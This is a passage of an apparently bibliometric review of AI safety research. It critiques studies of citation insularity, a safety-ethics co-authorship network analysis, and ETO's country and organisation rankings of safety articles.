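The highest possible internal citation ratio depends on a field's size. A field with 3% of the papers would reach 33 if it cited only itself (100% divided by 3%), while a field with 40% would reach only 2.5. A small field like safety can therefore have a much higher ratio than a large one without being more closed.

*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) shows how much a subfield's size can affect the share of its references that stay within it. Agent-based models simulate many interacting individuals, such as animals or cells. In ecology papers using these models, 83% of references were to ecology, while in oncology papers 69% were to oncology. In a null model that accounted for subfield size and publication year, ecology's share was usually between 58% and 65%, and oncology's between 2% and 5%. Oncology's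 share was therefore much further above chance than ecology's, even though it was lower.

Publication year is especially important for safety because the field has grown so quickly. In the Tracker's data, safety made up 6.1% of accepted papers in 2025 but 1.9% of those from 2019 to 2024. If 6% of a 2025 paper's references are to safety papers, that roughly matches the 2025 share but is about three times the share among papers that had already appeared. The best comparison probably lies between the two, because authors tend to cite recent work. A null model that matches each reference by year would address this problem.

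The choice of formula matters too. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* estimates the expected number of citations from paper counts alone:

expected citations from A to B = A's share of papers × B's share of papers × all citations

This formula assumes that papers in every field have the same number of recorded references. Computer vision had an internal ratio of 5.3. Vision papers made up 27% of the collection, so a ratio based on the share of their references that went to other vision papers could not exceed 3.7. The ratio was higher only because vision papers had more recorded references than average, so it partly measures how much they cite rather than which fields they cite.

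### How other AI fields cite each other

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives comparable figures for larger fields. Its dataset contains 32,559 papers from leading conferences and journals in language processing, machine learning and computer vision, with all the machine learning papers coming from NeurIPS. Semantic Scholar had reference data for 21,633 of these papers, which gave 138,049 citations between papers in the dataset. For 2022–2024, the ratios within each field were 1.99 for language processing, 2.26 for machine learning and 2.12 for vision.

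Vision papers cited machine learning at 1.12 times the expected rate, while machine learning papers cited vision at 0.65 times the expected rate. About 32% of the references in vision papers were to machine learning, and about 20% of those in machine learning papers were to vision. This difference is real, probably because vision researchers use general learning methods more than machine learning researchers use results about images.

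*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found the same asymmetry in five subfields from 2000 to 2024. Its ratio was 1.1 from vision to machine learning, but at most 0.3 from machine learning to any other subfield. That is less than half the 0.65 that Muntakim and colleagues found for machine learning and vision. Different periods and formulas may explain part of the gap. Missing data could explain more, because the five-subfield study identified papers by DOI and took their references from OpenAlex, where records for machine learning conferences are often poor.

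These results suggest that citing one's own field about twice as often as expected is normal in AI. A ratio above 1 would therefore not be enough to show that safety research is unusually isolated. Because safety research is much smaller than these fields, the fairest comparison would be with topics of similar size, such as federated learning or graph neural networks.

### Reward models

The closest thing to a direct measurement of citations between safety research and mainstream machine learning covers one part of alignment research, the study of reward models. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) examines whether researchers who work on reward models and those who work on evaluation metrics read each other's work. Both tools score generated text, but developers use reward models to train a language model toward better answers and evaluation metrics to compare systems.

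He took up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and retrieved the papers they cited, about 10,000 a year for each field. He assigned cited papers to fields by words in their titles or abstracts: "reward", "reinforcement" and "policy" for reward models, and "metric" and "metrics" for metrics. Almost 40% of the references in reward-model papers were to their own field, compared with about 15–20% for metrics papers. References between the fields made up less than 10%. A third field, which uses language models as judges, had too few papers for a firm result.

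Gehrmann sorted the cited papers by publication venue and found that reward-model papers mostly cited work from machine learning conferences. They cited much less from language processing, the neighbouring field with the longest experience of scoring generated text. Reward-model research was therefore separated from that field rather than from mainstream machine learning.

The 40% may also overstate how much reward-model researchers cite each other. Words such as "reinforcement" and "policy" appear throughout ordinary reinforcement learning papers, so many of the references counted as internal probably went to general machine learning work. Gehrmann didn't divide the shares by the size of each field, so they cannot be compared directly with the ratios above.

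Gehrmann tested whether the separation did any practical harm. One benchmark asks reward models which of two translations human judges preferred, but its creators had not tried any existing translation metric. Gehrmann added CometKiwi, a small metric that was three years old. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, it chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the better of two much larger language models. From English into German, it scored 68%, almost level with the better model's 69%. For translations into English, it was far behind, scoring 59% from both German and Chinese, while the better model scored 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. Reward-model researchers had therefore overlooked a useful tool, though it was not better overall.

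### Topics at ICLR

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, comes closer to the kind of table needed to study safety research. He used 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, including rejected ones. He grouped the papers into 113 topics using embeddings of their titles and abstracts, which left 12,102 papers without a topic. He then counted the references from each topic to every other topic for each pair of years.

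Two of the ten largest topics, adversarial robustness (1,000 papers) and explainable AI (572), belong to safety in the broad sense. Huang found many citations between related topics in the ten, such as image generation and models that combine images with text, and fewer between distant ones. But he reports raw counts, so a low count could mean either that papers on the two topics rarely cite each other or that one topic has few papers.

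Researchers could calculate the ratios from the same data. Adversarial robustness accounts for 4.2% of the 24,011 papers with a topic. If robustness papers received 8% of the references that explainable AI papers make within this set, the ratio would be 8/4.2, or 1.9. To measure how isolated robustness research is from mainstream machine learning, researchers would also have to add up the references from robustness papers to all 112 other topics.

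Huang also studied papers that were followed by more citations between topics, which he calls topic bridges. After a bridge paper appeared, citations between its topic and others rose from an average of 242 a year to 849, about 3.5 times as many. He presents this as the largest effect in the study and gives an average growth factor of 11.5, with a median of 4.4. The 11.5 is higher than 3.5 because it averages each paper's own growth factor, and very large increases pull that average up.

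Much of this growth could have happened without the bridge papers. ICLR received an average of 2,801 submissions a year in 2020–2021 and 8,006 in 2023–2025, so citations between topics would have nearly tripled even if authors' habits had stayed the same. In the appendix, Huang also defines bridge papers partly by a later increase in flow between topics, so some of the result follows from the definition. The figures are therefore weak evidence that individual papers can connect separate fields. Huang also does not report how many bridge papers came from safety topics.

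Huang's only other result close to safety is about safe reinforcement learning. He compared reviewers' scores with a citation-based measure of how far later papers moved away from the work a paper had built on. The 59 safe reinforcement learning papers ranked nine percentile points higher on this measure than on their review scores, one of the largest gaps in that direction. This might mean reviewers undervalued the topic, but the sample is small, and he found that rankings of individual papers changed greatly when he varied the calculation.

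His network also includes only references from one ICLR submission to another, so a safety paper that cites NeurIPS papers, company reports and forum posts but nothing from ICLR would have no references in it. He could match 77% of the papers to Semantic Scholar, and the unmatched ones were mostly recent or rejected.

### What average citation counts show

ETO's figures cover a much larger set of papers but do not record who cites them. In the first edition, for 2017–2022, ETO reported an average of 33 citations per safety article and 16 per AI article overall, a ratio of 2.1. In the second, for 2018–2023, the averages were 28 and 16, a ratio of 1.75.

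Total citations, estimated by multiplying the average by the number of articles, rose by 27% between the two editions, from about 990,000 to 1.26 million. The average fell because the number of articles rose by 50%, and many of the added articles were too new to have collected many citations. The fall therefore does not mean that safety research lost influence. Safety articles are also newer on average than other AI articles, so comparing papers of the same age would probably widen safety's lead.

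Where the articles appeared could explain much of that lead. Leading conferences attract the most citations, and in 2022 safety research in the broad sense was about three times as common there as in the AI literature as a whole. Suppose papers at leading conferences average 100 citations and all others average 12, whatever their topic. If 5% of AI articles and 15% of safety articles appeared at these conferences, the averages would be about 16 for AI and 25 for safety, even though safety papers had no advantage over others at the same conference.

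A few highly cited papers can also raise an average. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found that a small number of papers received a large share of the citations in each of the five subfields. In ETO's first edition, ten safety papers with 10,000 citations each would have added more than three citations to the average for all 30,000 papers. ETO's posts do not give the median, which would show how often a typical safety paper is cited.

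Finally, the citations might come mainly from other safety papers. Each of those citations is also a reference in a safety article, which limits how many there can be. Even if 15,000 newer safety articles also cited this set, the 45,000 articles would have to average 22 references to it to account for all 990,000 citations. Gehrmann's sample had roughly 33 references per paper, and about 13 of the references in each of his reward-model papers were to work in their own field. If safety articles did the same, they would account for about 20 of the 33 citations that each article in the set received on average, leaving 13 from elsewhere.

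This rough calculation suggests that safety research in ETO's broad sense has a substantial readership outside the field. Those readers may not all be machine learning researchers, because doctors and engineers also cite work on explainability. Some of the citations are to articles that ETO's classifier wrongly labelled as safety research. Because the broad definition includes large subjects such as adversarial examples and fairness, the average is also a poor measure of how often mainstream researchers cite work on misalignment or loss of control.

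### Forum posts and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The claim that safety is insular mostly concerns this narrower field, whose researchers publish a lot of work on forums. No published study appears to count how often research papers cite posts on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, and the large citation databases usually omit references to these posts. Suppose a safety paper cites 12 safety papers, 28 other papers and 5 forum posts on safety. Safety work makes up 38% of its references, but only 30% if the posts are left out. Citation databases may therefore make the field look more open than it is.

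*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post about co-authorship, leaves out citation data for lack of a good way to handle a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. The alignment papers that Kirchner and colleagues collected cite many arXiv papers outside the collection, but the data lack the counts needed to calculate the ratio of outside to inside references.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would make a good test case for how often mainstream machine learning cites safety research. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* put its citations on Google Scholar at about 5,000. That is more than twice the number of safety papers the Tracker found at three conferences over eight years, so many of the citations must come from papers published elsewhere or on other subjects. But ETO's broad definition of safety research covers about 56,000 articles for 2019–2024 alone, so all 5,000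 citations could come from safety research under that definition.

By reading a random sample of 400 papers that cite a safety paper, researchers could estimate the share that come from outside safety research to within about five percentage points. They would also need to set aside papers that mention the safety paper only in passing.

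## Who writes with whom in safety and ethics research

In the main co-authorship study of AI safety, posted in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller examine how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. A revised version appeared in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the two communities are deeply separated and that a small number of people connect them. Their data show some separation, but less than their headline figure of 83.1% suggests, and give little support to the claim that the connection is unusually fragile.

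### From papers to labelled authors

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve venues. Four are general AI and machine learning conferences, five cover language processing, and three are specialised (FAccT and AIES for ethics, and SaTML for secure and trustworthy machine learning). They kept the 11,831 papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to classify whether safety or ethics was each paper's main topic, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

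Two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them. They agreed with each other on 111, or 92.5%. Roytburg and Miller call this figure Cohen's kappa, but it is the raw agreement rate, which doesn't correct for chance as kappa does.

The filters seem to have worked differently across conferences. The keywords matched 13% of NeurIPS papers but only 6% of ICLR papers, although the two conferences publish similar research. The model then kept 53% of the selected NeurIPS papers and 98% of the ICLR ones. In a network study, wrongly dropping a paper also removes the links between its authors.

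The labels come from the keywords:

paper's score = safety keyword matches ÷ all keyword matches

If a paper matches "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "misinformation", its score is 2/3. Papers that score 1 are purely safety (2,874 papers), those that score 0 are purely ethics (2,959), and those in between are mixed (609). Roytburg and Miller then combined the scores of each author's papers in the same way, so an author is purely safety only if all of their papers are.

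The keyword lists determine what the two fields contain. Ethics keywords include "hate speech", "copyright" and "data privacy". The safety keywords reflect a broad notion of safety and include "interpretability", "explainability" and "human feedback".

The author network has 4,564 members, because Roytburg and Miller left out everyone with only one paper in the collection. This changes the mix of authors a great deal:

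| Authors | Number | Purely safety | Purely ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one paper | 16,126 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| With two or more papers | 4,564 | 27% | 22% | 51% |

The first row is the difference between their totals for all authors and for those in the network. More than half of the people in the network are mixed, meaning they have used both vocabularies. If an author's papers were random picks from the 6,442, the chance of being mixed would be 59% with two papers and 81% with three. Authors therefore specialise, but many have crossed over at least once. Some crossed over in vocabulary only, because a safety researcher with ten papers counts as mixed if one abstract contains "transparency", which is on the ethics list.

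### Why the total is higher than both parts

Homophily is the fraction of links in a network that join members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1% for the whole author network, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The figure for the whole network is higher than the other two because of how they counted.

Suppose the network has 277 links between safety authors, 214 between ethics authors and 100 cross-links, which join a safety author to an ethics author. The three figures are then:

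- safety: 277 ÷ (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- ethics: 214 ÷ (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- total: (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The 100 links between safety and ethics authors are included in each field's figures but counted only once in the total, so each field looks more open in its own figures than it does in the total. Counting links separately for each author removes this discrepancy. A link between two safety authors then counts twice, once for each author, so safety authors have 554 links to other safety authors and 100 to ethics authors. That puts 85% of their links within their own field, compared with 81% for ethics authors.

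Some homophily would occur even if researchers ignored the boundary between the fields. In this example, safety authors account for 55% of link ends and ethics authors for 45%. If the ends were paired at random, about 51% of links would join two authors from the same field (0.55² + 0.45²). The observed share of same-field links is therefore about 32 percentage points above chance.

### What happened to the mixed authors

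Roytburg and Miller interpret the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That share can't be so high, because mixed authors make up 51% of the network. If mixed authors have as many co-authors on average as everyone else, the other authors account for only 49% of the ends of links, so at most 49% of links can join two of them. The true share is probably lower, because authors with many papers are more likely to be mixed and also tend to have more co-authors.

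Under the labelling rule, a purely safety author also cannot share a paper with a purely ethics author, because that paper would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. If the calculation had left out mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%.

The calculation must therefore have included mixed authors. In all ten sets of homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report, including the main result, the total follows from the safety and ethics figures, to within rounding, if everyone belongs to one of two groups. If mixed authors had been a third group, links between them would have added another quantity to the total, and this match would be a remarkable coincidence. The calculation probably put each mixed author on the side their papers leaned towards, though Roytburg and Miller do not describe this step.

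The 83.1% therefore means that co-authors usually share a main field. Someone with six safety papers and four ethics papers would count as a safety author, and their links to other safety authors would count as evidence that the two fields are separate.

### Two null models

Roytburg and Miller compared the observed homophily with two null models, which estimate what it would be by chance. Each used 1,000 random versions of the network. The first keeps every link in place and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among authors, to test whether the labels are related to who works with whom. The second keeps each author's number of co-authors but reconnects the links at random, to test whether some authors' large numbers of co-authors could alone produce the result. The observed homophily was far above what either model produced, with p-values well below 0.01.

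Neither model accounts for authors' labels coming partly from the papers that link them. Suppose two co-authors have three papers each and share one. If a coin toss decides whether each paper is on safety or ethics, and each author gets the label of most of their papers, the two authors' labels match 62.5% of the time, although nobody had any preference. If they share two of their three papers, the figure is 75%. Shuffling authors' labels breaks this connection, so the baseline for homophily is too low. A fairer null model would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

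Shuffling labels among researchers gives a sound comparison when the labels don't depend on the papers they wrote. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* to study race and gender among 5,348 computer science professors in the United States. The comparison is sound there because a paper has no effect on its authors' race or gender. White, East Asian and Indian professors wrote with members of their own group more often than chance predicts, while men and women did not.

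Roytburg and Miller also built a second network that largely avoids the problem. Its points are papers, and two papers are linked if they have an author in common. Each paper's label comes from its own keywords, and only 9.5% of papers are mixed. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, while random mixing would give about 52%. The difference between the two networks is easier to see in the cross-links:

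| Network | Cross-links observed | Cross-links under random mixing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 17% | 49% | 0.34 |
| Papers | 29% | 48% | 0.60 |

Roytburg and Miller attribute the lower homophily of the paper network to a few "bridge" authors who publish in both fields. Such authors surely contribute, but the circular labels in the author network would also make its homophily higher than the paper network's. The paper network probably gives the better estimate of how separate the fields are. In that network, safety and ethics papers share authors about 60% as often as they would under random mixing.

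Large author teams can distort the figures too. Veldt (2023), in *Article published in Science Advances*, notes that researchers have traditionally measured homophily on a graph of pairs, although many social interactions happen in groups. A two-author paper adds one link to the author network, while a ten-author paper adds 45. If all ten authors lean towards safety, one project counts as 45 collaborations within the field.

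### Bridge authors

A safety researcher and an ethics researcher who share a co-author are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest paths of co-authorship between safety authors and ethics authors and counted how many pass through the authors with the most co-authors. The top 1%, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the paths, and the top 5%, about 228, were on 88.1%.

Most of this concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics. When the labels were shuffled, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. Shortest paths in any network tend to run through its best-connected members, as air journeys between small towns do through large airports. Only the remaining differences, 5.1 percentage points for the top 1% and 1.7 for the top 5%, need explaining. Both are statistically significant but small.

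The abstracts of both versions attribute more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table behind this result is about authors. A reader of the abstract alone might conclude that a few hundred interdisciplinary papers connect the two fields, when the calculation concerns a few hundred people with many co-authors, regardless of what they wrote about.

### Is the connection fragile?

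To see how much depends on these people, Roytburg and Miller removed up to 200 of the best-connected authors and recalculated the shares. They write that connectivity drops much faster than in the null models and describe the link between the fields as extremely fragile. Their table does not support this. For the top 5%, it gives the following shares of paths:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
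|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share falls least in the real network, by 37 percentage points, versus 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

After the 100 best-connected authors are removed, the top 1% carry 0.0% of the paths, but the same happens in both null models. This is probably because the top 1% is a fixed list of about 46 people, all of whom are among the 100 removed. In *Closing the Gap*, a blog post about the study, Leclerc concluded that without these authors "the connectivity between the two communities drops to zero". The table doesn't support this conclusion, because it records only which authors the paths run through, and after the removals the paths may run through other people. Testing fragility would require counting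 how many pairs of safety and ethics authors can still reach each other, and comparing the loss with the loss among pairs within each field.

The homophily figures are better evidence that well-connected authors matter. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, about 9% of the network, homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%, so links between the fields fell from 17% of all links to 9%. Some of this is expected because prolific authors have had more chances to write in both fields. Still, much of the contact between the fields goes through senior or highly collaborative people.

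According to the first version's abstract, removing a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation". The published abstract omits that sentence but still describes interdisciplinary work as structurally fragile.

### How many steps apart

Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of authors can reach each other within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
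|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At three steps, pairs of researchers from different fields are the least likely to be connected. At five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to form a looser network, perhaps because their field includes law, philosophy and social science, where people more often write alone or in small teams. At seven steps, the connection rates for cross-field pairs and the average same-field pair differ by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

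The paper's text instead emphasises that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, against 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. This gap of 4.6 points probably exaggerates the separation. Shuffling labels among a set of authors should bring the figure for cross-field pairs close to the average for all pairs in that set. If the set contains only purely safety and purely ethics authors, that average is about 18.6% across the three kinds of pair in the table. For it to reach 21.5%, more than 80% of the authors would have to be safety authors.

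The most likely explanation is that the table leaves out mixed authors, but the shuffling moves safety and ethics labels onto them. Mixed authors tend to have more papers and so more connections, which would raise the shuffled figure. The gap would be only 1.7 points if measured against an average of 18.6%.

All these distances are also longer than the real ones, because the network links two people only if they wrote a safety or ethics paper together. Two researchers who have written five papers together on machine translation, but none on safety or ethics, are not linked.

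### Why the fields might be apart

Roytburg and Miller think two arguments keep the communities apart. Critics of safety research object that concern about unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Critics of ethics research object that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into something an engineer can build. Both disputes are real, but the network can't show that they cause the separation. Researchers also write with people who share their department, conferences and training. About a fifth of the 6,442 papers came from FAccT and AIES, and many of the social scientists who publish there may never have met a machine learning researcher who works on robustness.

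Comparing safety and ethics with two fields whose researchers are not in dispute would help explain why safety and ethics researchers rarely write together. If computer vision and language processing researchers wrote together just as rarely, ordinary specialisation would be enough to explain the result. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison with the same method.

Safety and ethics researchers work on some of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the websites of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. One of the two authors labelled the risks in each paper by hand. They highlight seven kinds of risk that both fields address, including poor benchmarks, weak governance, malicious use and systems that nobody can interpret.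 The fields often approach these risks differently. When real-world data differ from the training data, for example, safety papers examine whether the system performs worse, while ethics papers examine whether it becomes less fair.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also turned each title and abstract into an embedding and found that safety and ethics papers have become more similar over the years, mainly because the safety papers have moved towards the ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. The sources of their safety papers also changed over time, since 383 came from an earlier review that ended in 2023. Roytburg and Miller pooled all their years into one network, so their results can't show whether collaboration has increased too.

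Two groups can also have few joint papers for different reasons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish open hostility, refusal to engage, and a polite division of labour in which each group keeps to its own agenda. All three would produce the same gap in a co-authorship network but would need different remedies. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared benchmarks, joint conference tracks and research that combines methods from both fields, such as using interpretability tools to audit a system for bias. These measures would help more if the groups rarely meet than if they disagree about which harms matter.

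### Collaboration within safety research

*What holds AI safety together*, the other main co-authorship study, covers 200 hand-picked safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors, but has no ethics group. To keep large teams from dominating the network, it divides the strength of each link by the square root of the number of other authors on the paper. A ten-author paper therefore adds the equivalent of 15 full links instead of 45.

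Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected group. This is weaker evidence of a united field than it sounds, because the papers average at least nine authors, and one shared member is enough to connect two whole teams. The creators also chose papers that practitioners consider central to the field, and prominent researchers probably appear on many of them.

They found that people with affiliations at several institutions make up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest paths between others. They conclude that such people keep the field connected. Part of the pattern may simply reflect how many papers each person has written. An author with only one paper can't lie on a shortest path between two others, because all of that author's co-authors are already linked to each other. Someone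 with several papers is more likely both to have a high betweenness score and to have changed employers between papers.

The study also reports assortativity, which adjusts homophily for chance:

assortativity = (observed homophily − expected homophily) ÷ (1 − expected homophily)

A value of 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. The network of institutions has a value of 0.087, apparently for separation by type of institution, such as university or company. The same formula applied to Roytburg and Miller's figures gives about 0.66 for authors and 0.40 for papers. Whether someone works on safety or ethics therefore seems to matter much more for collaboration than whether their employer is a university or a company. The comparison is rough because the institutional network leaves out links between colleagues at the same institution, and including them would raise its value.

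Commenters on the post thought 200 papers were too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, lists about 185 papers of its own, and that its fellows often work with mentors from other institutions. Leaving out these papers could make universities look more central than they are. The creators replied that they planned to repeat the analysis with a larger collection.

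### The missing comparison with mainstream machine learning

Neither network measures how separate safety research is from mainstream machine learning. Roytburg and Miller discarded about 96,000 of their 102,329 papers before building their network, including nearly all of the ordinary machine learning research. A safety researcher who has also written 20 papers on image generation with colleagues outside safety looks the same in it as one who writes only about safety. The homophily of 83.1% doesn't measure this separation either, because every link in the network joins two people who have written at least two safety or ethics papers.

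Researchers could label every paper in the full set, including those on ordinary machine learning, and count how often safety papers share authors with other papers from the same years and conferences. Shuffling the labels within each year and conference would show how many shared authors to expect by chance. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and the filtered papers, and the conference records they started from are public.

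## Which countries, institutions and companies produce safety research

Rankings of countries and institutions depend on affiliations, the employers that authors list on their papers. ETO credits an article to the location of the listed employer, whatever the author's nationality. If a professor moves from a university in Texas to one in Tokyo, her earlier articles still count for the United States and her later ones count for Japan.

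### Shared papers and missing affiliations

ETO credits each article in full to every country and organisation listed on it. This method, called full counting, favours countries and institutions whose researchers often join large or international teams.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies with American universities using fractional counting, which divides credit for a paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half the paper and half the paper's citations. Fractional counting shrank the sample by about two-fifths because many of the papers also had authors at other institutions.

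Missing affiliations cause a different problem. ETO keeps articles without them in a field's total but may not credit them to any country, which lowers every country's share:

reported share = true share × fraction of articles with a recorded country

A country that produces 30% of all articles would appear to produce only 21% if ETO knew the country for 70% of them. This calculation assumes that affiliations are missing equally often for every country. If they are missing more often for one country, its output will also be understated relative to that of other countries.

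Gaps in affiliation data are common. According to Crossref's *Insights from a roundtable on author affiliation metadata*, only one in three journal articles from 2023 and 2024 has affiliation data in Crossref's registry, a basic source for other databases. In ETO's corpus, 28% of the distinct organisations have no country listed.

Many safety articles probably have no recorded country either. The ten leading countries have 31,796 safety articles for 2019–2024, at most 57% of the estimated worldwide total of about 56,000. Japan is tenth with 931, so it would take 26 more countries with Japan's output to account for the rest. Output usually falls quickly further down a ranking.

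### The leading countries

ETO gives these figures for 2019–2024. Highly cited articles are the 10% with the most citations in each year.

| Country | Articles | Share of total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 35.5 | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32.3 | 264 |
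| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 37.8 | 313 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 39.8 | 209 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 50.9 | 230 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 109% | 32.0 | below 100 |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 176% | 25.5 | 100 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 26.9 | below 100 |

Singapore (165) and South Korea (99) are also among the top ten for highly cited articles, though not for articles overall.

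China is quickly catching up with the United States. Its output grew 4.65-fold from 2019 to 2024 while American output grew 1.66-fold, so the American lead shrank by almost two-thirds. If both grew at a constant rate, American output rose from about 1,500 articles to about 2,500, and Chinese output from about 460 to about 2,100. India's output grew much faster, but from perhaps 65 articles.

The United States has about 1.8 times as many articles as China, both in total and among those highly cited, and about 14% of each country's articles are highly cited. The average American article has more citations, but American output has grown more slowly, so its articles are older on average and have had more time to be cited. Newer articles lower India's average, but age can't explain why only 4% of Indian articles are highly cited, because ETO selects highly cited articles from each year separately.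 Australia has the highest rate in the table, at 19%.

Safety is a larger part of AI research in the United States than in China. ETO counts 261,681 American and 459,932 Chinese articles on AI as a whole for the same years. Safety articles therefore make up about 4.5% of AI research in the United States and 1.5% in China. These figures leave out research published only in Chinese, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

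### Why the American share has fallen

The American share of safety research has nearly halved over ETO's three editions, while the Chinese share has stayed at 12%:

| Period | US, all articles | China, all articles | US, highly cited | China, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Each edition shares five of its six years with the one before, so falls of nine or ten percentage points are suspiciously large. In the first edition, 40% of ETO's 30,000 articles were American, or about 12,000. In the second, 30% of 45,000 were American, or about 13,500. If the American share was 40% in every year of the first edition and safety research grew evenly, dropping 2017 removed about 900 American articles, so 2023 can have added only about 2,400, compared with about 3,600 for 2022.

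American output would have had to shrink in a year when safety research as a whole grew sharply, unless the American share was already falling steeply by 2022. More likely, many of the newest articles, or many that ETO had newly added for earlier years, had no recorded affiliation.

The evidence on the second fall is better, because ETO overhauled its data between the two editions. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes new software for matching authors to organisations, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations to the merged corpus and corrected others. Some publication counts fell as a result. ETO also removed Web of Science, which cut about 7% of all publications, but found the loss fairly even across regions and fields.

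The published figures suggest that the overhaul removed roughly a fifth of American safety articles. The new data include 11,829 articles for 2019–2024, while the old data had about 13,500 for 2018–2023. If output grew at a constant rate, the new data include about 1,350 articles from 2018 and 2,500 from 2024. Subtracting the 2024 articles and adding those from 2018 gives a new total of about 10,700 for 2018–2023. Uneven growth would change this estimate very little.

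If the worldwide total for 2018–2023 stayed at 45,000, the revision lowered the American share from 30% to about 24%, and the change of years lowered it further to 21%. If losing Web of Science also reduced the total by 7%, the revised share was closer to 26%. The revision therefore accounts for roughly half to two-thirds of the second fall.

The American share of all AI research fell much less, from 18% in ETO's first edition to 14% in the latest. The same overhaul affected those figures, so it can explain the steeper fall in safety research only if it affected safety articles more. That is possible, because many safety articles are preprints and conference papers, which often have poor affiliation data. But safety research has probably also spread to countries that produced little of it before.

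### Universities and companies

The organisations with the most safety articles for 2019–2024 are universities, research institutes and two companies, according to ETO:

| Organisation | Articles | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 |
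| Stanford University | 445 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | not in the top ten |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | not in the top ten |
| Microsoft | 326 | 86 |

Tsinghua has the largest number of highly cited articles, and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (75) and the University of Washington (73) enter the top ten. A third of Google's articles are highly cited, compared with a quarter each of Tsinghua's and Microsoft's and a fifth of Carnegie Mellon's.

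Safety research in ETO's broad sense is spread across many organisations. The ten organisations have 4,424 articles between them, or at most 8% of the total.

The order of the organisations is less certain than it appears in the table. In the previous edition, ETO listed Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the three biggest producers, and Tsinghua was the only organisation in the top ten that was not American. Google is now seventh, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Munich have entered the list. The new affiliation software probably caused much of this change, since the two editions cover five of the same years.

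After Google and Microsoft, the leading companies are IBM (241), Amazon (194), Tencent (162), Alibaba (125), Meta (124), the German engineering company Robert Bosch (93), Nvidia (83) and Baidu (76). Companies such as Bosch appear partly because the broad definition of safety research includes work on making driving systems robust.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on this list, although both are prominent in safety research in the narrow sense. They publish much of their work on their own websites, which the large databases cover poorly. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, one of ETO's sources. ETO also doesn't combine parts of a company with their parent, so a paper from "Google Cloud Services" may not count toward Google's total.

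### Dedicated organisations and their funders

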